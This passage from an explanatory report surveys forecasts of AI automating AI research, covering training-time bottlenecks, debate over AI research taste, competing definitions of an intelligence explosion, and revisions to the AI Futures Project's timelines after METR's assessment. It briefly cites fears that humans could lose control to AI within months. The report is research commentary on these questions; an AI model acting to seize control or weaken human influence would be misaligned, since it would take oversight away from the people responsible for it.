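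Training time is one bottleneck that outsiders can examine. Chan and colleagues note that a leading company's training run can take three months or more. If AI takes over AI research in July 2027, only two such runs, one after the other, would fit into the rest of the year. A forecaster who then expects AI to automate all white-collar work before 2028 must expect either very large gains from each run or ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention the second possibility but say nobody knows how much improvement it allows.

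Forecasters disagree most about whether skill at coding will lead to good research judgement. In the interviews, fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that experts with decades of experience struggle to spot those few, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. A company researcher thought a model would only need to rank its own answers reliably for people's time to stop limiting progress.

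The evidence since then is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would work. They also describe an automated system that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Yet GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. According to Mowshowitz, people often name "research taste" as the main thing AI still lacks.

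Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Progress that became ten times as fast and then stayed at that pace would meet only the first definition. Warnings that people will soon lose "control" are also ambiguous. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project fears this could happen within 3 to 12 months, and an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

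### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research. But the dates of some forecasts about the period before that have passed, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are the best documented of these.

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought 2027 was the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028. In December 2025, the project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Model* (2025) says this was largely because the team now expected less speedup from AI before full automation.

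Newspapers exaggerated the change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the project replied that the press had compared the most likely dates from its old forecast with the median dates from its new one. A median can be years later than the most likely date if there is a substantial chance of a long delay.

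The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. After METR's assessment, Lifland moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the original scenario, and the December model's estimate of AI's help was too low. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance.

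Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, had predicted that AI would make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Pachocki was more accurate. He had forecast AI "research interns" by September 2026, and OpenAI announced that month that it had them, though it relied on its own measurements.

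One of the interviewed researchers guessed in 2025 that AI might need another five doublings to reach a time horizon of 40 hours, which implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter. By March 2026, AI had completed at least three and a half of those doublings with Mythos Preview.

These misses are a reason to take early dates seriously, but the newest forecasts rest heavily on one uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought causes other than the loop had probably contributed more to the acceleration in late 2025. Lifland moved his median about three years, largely because of METR's assessment, and could move it back after a disappointing year. Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly in November. He thinks the companies' earlier statements should already have persuaded people, and he warns against plans that work only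 if the decisive events happen in 2027.
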